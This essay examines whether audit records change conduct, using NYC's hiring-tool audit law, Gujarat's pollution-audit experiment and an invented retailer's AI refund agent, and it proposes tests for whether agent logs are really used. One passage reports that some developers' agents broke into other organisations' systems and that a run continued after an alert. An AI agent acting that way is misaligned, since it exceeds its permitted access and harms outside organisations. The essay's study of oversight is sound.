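| Demonstrated | Prove safety to outsiders | The risk team sends an auditor a report on approvals |
| Administrative | Set rules and follow them | Supervisors must enter a reason for each approval |
| Physical | Change the working environment | An engineer removes the account field from the refund tool |

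Only the last of these would have prevented the 3 March payment without anyone noticing a problem. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds and struggled to get physical changes made. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. If log review follows the same pattern, a compliance team will read and report on sessions but have no power to change the harness. The retailer could ask whether anyone outside that team would notice if the reviews stopped for a month.

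The blog post's author thinks safety is about helping people deal with risk, and objects that none of the four kinds captures this. Another objection is that work done for show can still be useful, since a report that reassures the board may be why it pays for logging at all. But regulators do need evidence when they try to influence frontline work indirectly, by regulating management systems. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session with Provan and Rae hosted by the Australian regulator Comcare, asked what evidence inspectors rely on when they do this. The EU's AI Act takes much the same approach by requiring providers to have a quality management system.

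### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is probably the best-measured case in AI regulation, although it covers hiring and promotion software rather than AI agents and requires audits rather than logs. Since July 2023, employers using such software have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results on their websites and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

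To find out how many employers complied, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) trained 155 students to look for audit reports and notices as job seekers would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

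An employer that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said it did not apply to them. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might have an audit that it preferred not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether the missing document is a breach.

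The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below that level. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

An employer could have a financial reason to withhold a poor audit result. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a poor impact ratio would be evidence in it. Selective posting can badly distort the public record. Suppose auditors test 200 tools and half have a ratio below 0.8. If employers post 18 of the 100 good results and one of the 100 poor ones, the public will see 19 audits, about 95% of them favourable.

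An audit can also hide a problem by combining data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for apparently merging data from different jobs and employers. In an invented example, a tool selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women for one job, and 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for another. The women's selection rate is 0.4 times the men's for the second job, but 0.94 times the men's when the two jobs are combined (470 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors or standards bodies decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

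At least one employer did change its conduct. It told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. It is unknown whether this made hiring fairer, since the people who replaced the tool may be biased too. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University's graduates, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect.

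### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven breaches, and several could involve one company, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements.

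The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department never checked whether its complaint system worked. The Comptroller's staff tested it by calling the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

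The department's staff also did not use its workbook for checking compliance, and they could have asked the city's technology office for help. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

Power's argument fits this case well, because almost nobody closely examined the documents the law produced. But the case is weaker evidence that AI audits can't work, since few audits reached anyone able to act on them. A fairer test would need accurate reports and a regulator that used them.

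### The Gujarat experiment

Such a test took place in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential have to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports. In practice, the regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave them little attention.

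Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for some factories and compared them with the rest. Their sample had 473 factories, of which they randomly placed 233 in the reformed system for two years. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Other factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often less than it cost to take the measurements.
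- Independent engineers returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers took measurements at factories in the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little notice.

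| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so better auditors alone can't explain the result.

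About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Duflo and colleagues found that the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The estimate for average pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the ordinary group, and falls to 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

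The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all the parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but this comparison was not randomised.

### What would have to be true of AI audits

The Gujarat result contradicts the strongest sceptical claim, that audits inevitably become a ritual. But some of the conditions that produced the result are hard to reproduce for AI.

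An engineer can measure a chimney's pollution against a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement. Some of an agent's conduct is equally easy to measure, such as whether a refund went to the account that made the payment. Other conduct requires judgement, such as whether an agent gave a customer a misleading impression, and two honest auditors may disagree. A log protected from alteration is in one respect easier to re-check than a chimney's emissions, because it doesn't change between visits.

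Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. In the first year in Gujarat, 42 firms did this work, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Few organisations can assess the most capable AI models, and developers would object to giving a randomly chosen auditor access to their secrets. Auditing the approval records of an ordinary customer-service agent takes less specialised skill, so an industry body could probably assign those auditors more easily.

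Accurate reports also mattered because the regulator could punish factories. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the sample. The White House accord, by contrast, has no legal penalty, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their own assessors. An accurate report on an agent might change little if it led only to a discussion with the agent's developer.

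Finally, the experiment lasted two years. With more time, factories might have found ways to influence the auditors assigned to them.

### Evidence from organisations that use AI

Reviews of public bodies support some of the sceptics' concerns, though they cover AI systems in general rather than agents' logs. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined four state agencies over a period that Government Technology gives as January 2019 to November 2024. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that none had regularly audited its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. Only the motor vehicles department had its own AI policies, and it had exempted its facial recognition system from review. BABL AI sells AI audits, so it has a reason to emphasise such gaps.

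A later review criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. The longer list may be progress, but it does not show whether anyone has examined the tools on it.

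Surveys of companies that run agents rarely show whether audit records change conduct either. Most practitioners who answered Pan and colleagues' question on testing had people review their agents' work, but that doesn't show how many sessions the reviewers read, how soon they read them or what they changed. Surveys by vendors such as Sinch and BSI are weaker evidence still, because the vendors have services to sell and their figures don't measure whether anyone uses the records.

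Incidents provide better evidence, although only about companies where something went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic used their records to change tests, monitors or training, but they made many of these changes only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Four tests of use

A company can check, without waiting for an incident, whether it uses its own records. The results below are invented and cover one quarter at the retailer, when its screening software flagged 400 sessions.

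| Test | How to measure it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to reading | Compare the session's time with the log store's record of who opened it | Median of 2 days |
| Flags resolved | Count flags with a decision and a reason within a week | 380 of 400 |
| Decisions that cite the record | Check which changes to instructions, tools or permissions refer to a session | 6 of 40 |
| Planted faults found | Add copies of sessions with known faults and follow them to a correction | 4 of 20 |

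Staff could achieve the first two results, which would look good in a report to the board, by opening sessions without reading them carefully and closing hundreds of flags with the same sentence. The fourth result suggests that this is happening. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, but even 44% would be poor.

The retailer could check this with a second review, like the second visit in Gujarat. Suppose reviewers dismissed 360 of the flags as false alarms. A second person reads a random 72 of them without seeing the first decisions and finds that nine were real. That rate of 12.5% implies that reviewers wrongly dismissed about 45 of the 360.

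A decision that cites the record may not have been influenced by it, because people can add a reference after they have made up their minds. It helps to ask what they would have done without the record. The company should also count decisions to leave an agent unchanged as uses of the record. An engineer who reads 30 sessions and correctly concludes that a complaint was unfounded has used the log as much as one who reads it and rewrites the harness.

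A planted fault tests the most if the company follows it through to a decision, because finding a fault does not ensure that anyone acts on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders identified the cause of an alert, but the run continued. The retailer could plant a session that warrants suspending the agent, then check whether the warning reaches someone with the authority to suspend it and what that person decides. The Comptroller's calls to the 311 helpline tested the first part of such a route, and it usually failed.

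These measures can lose their value once people have a reason to improve the numbers. A bonus for closing flags would encourage quick dismissals. The accuracy payments in Gujarat were safer because they depended on someone else's measurements. If the retailer rewards reviewers, it should base the reward on re-read sessions and planted faults, without telling reviewers in advance which sessions those are.

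### When one record can serve both purposes

In Gujarat, the same pollution reading served both compliance and improvement, which companies often treat as competing for the same staff and budget. It showed the regulator which factories exceeded the limit and gave those factories a reason to run cleaner. In New York, an unfavourable audit could have shown an employer what to fix, but publishing it would have given claimants evidence. The main difference was that factories in Gujarat's reformed system could not choose their auditor, while New York's employers could often decide whether to publish an audit.

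Whether a record changes conduct also depends on what it measures. An auditor can use an "approved: yes" entry to check whether supervisors followed the €500 rule, but it is little help to an engineer, because the incorrect 3 March refund has the same entry as a correct one. When the engineer compares refund accounts with the original payment accounts, the auditor can use the number of mismatches to judge whether the control works, and the engineer can open the sessions with mismatches to find the causes.

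*Pramana* (2026) proposes something similar for automated decisions, including hiring. The system would record each claim it made about a candidate and the source of that claim. An auditor could use these records instead of reconstructing scores from logs, and a rejected applicant could use them to contest the decision. This design would still need testing with real auditors and applicants.

An audit record can change conduct only if someone who reads it has the power to act on it. If the list of mismatches goes only to a compliance team that can't change the order tool, the tool may keep returning old bank details while the team accurately reports each wrong refund.

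Even a well-designed record leaves some conflicts between the needs of engineers and auditors. Engineers need to speculate about causes and will often be wrong, while auditors need statements that someone has checked. A company can reasonably keep the engineers' working notes separate from the audit record, as long as both refer to the same sessions. It has much less reason to keep separate counts of wrong refunds, since it would have to explain any difference between them.
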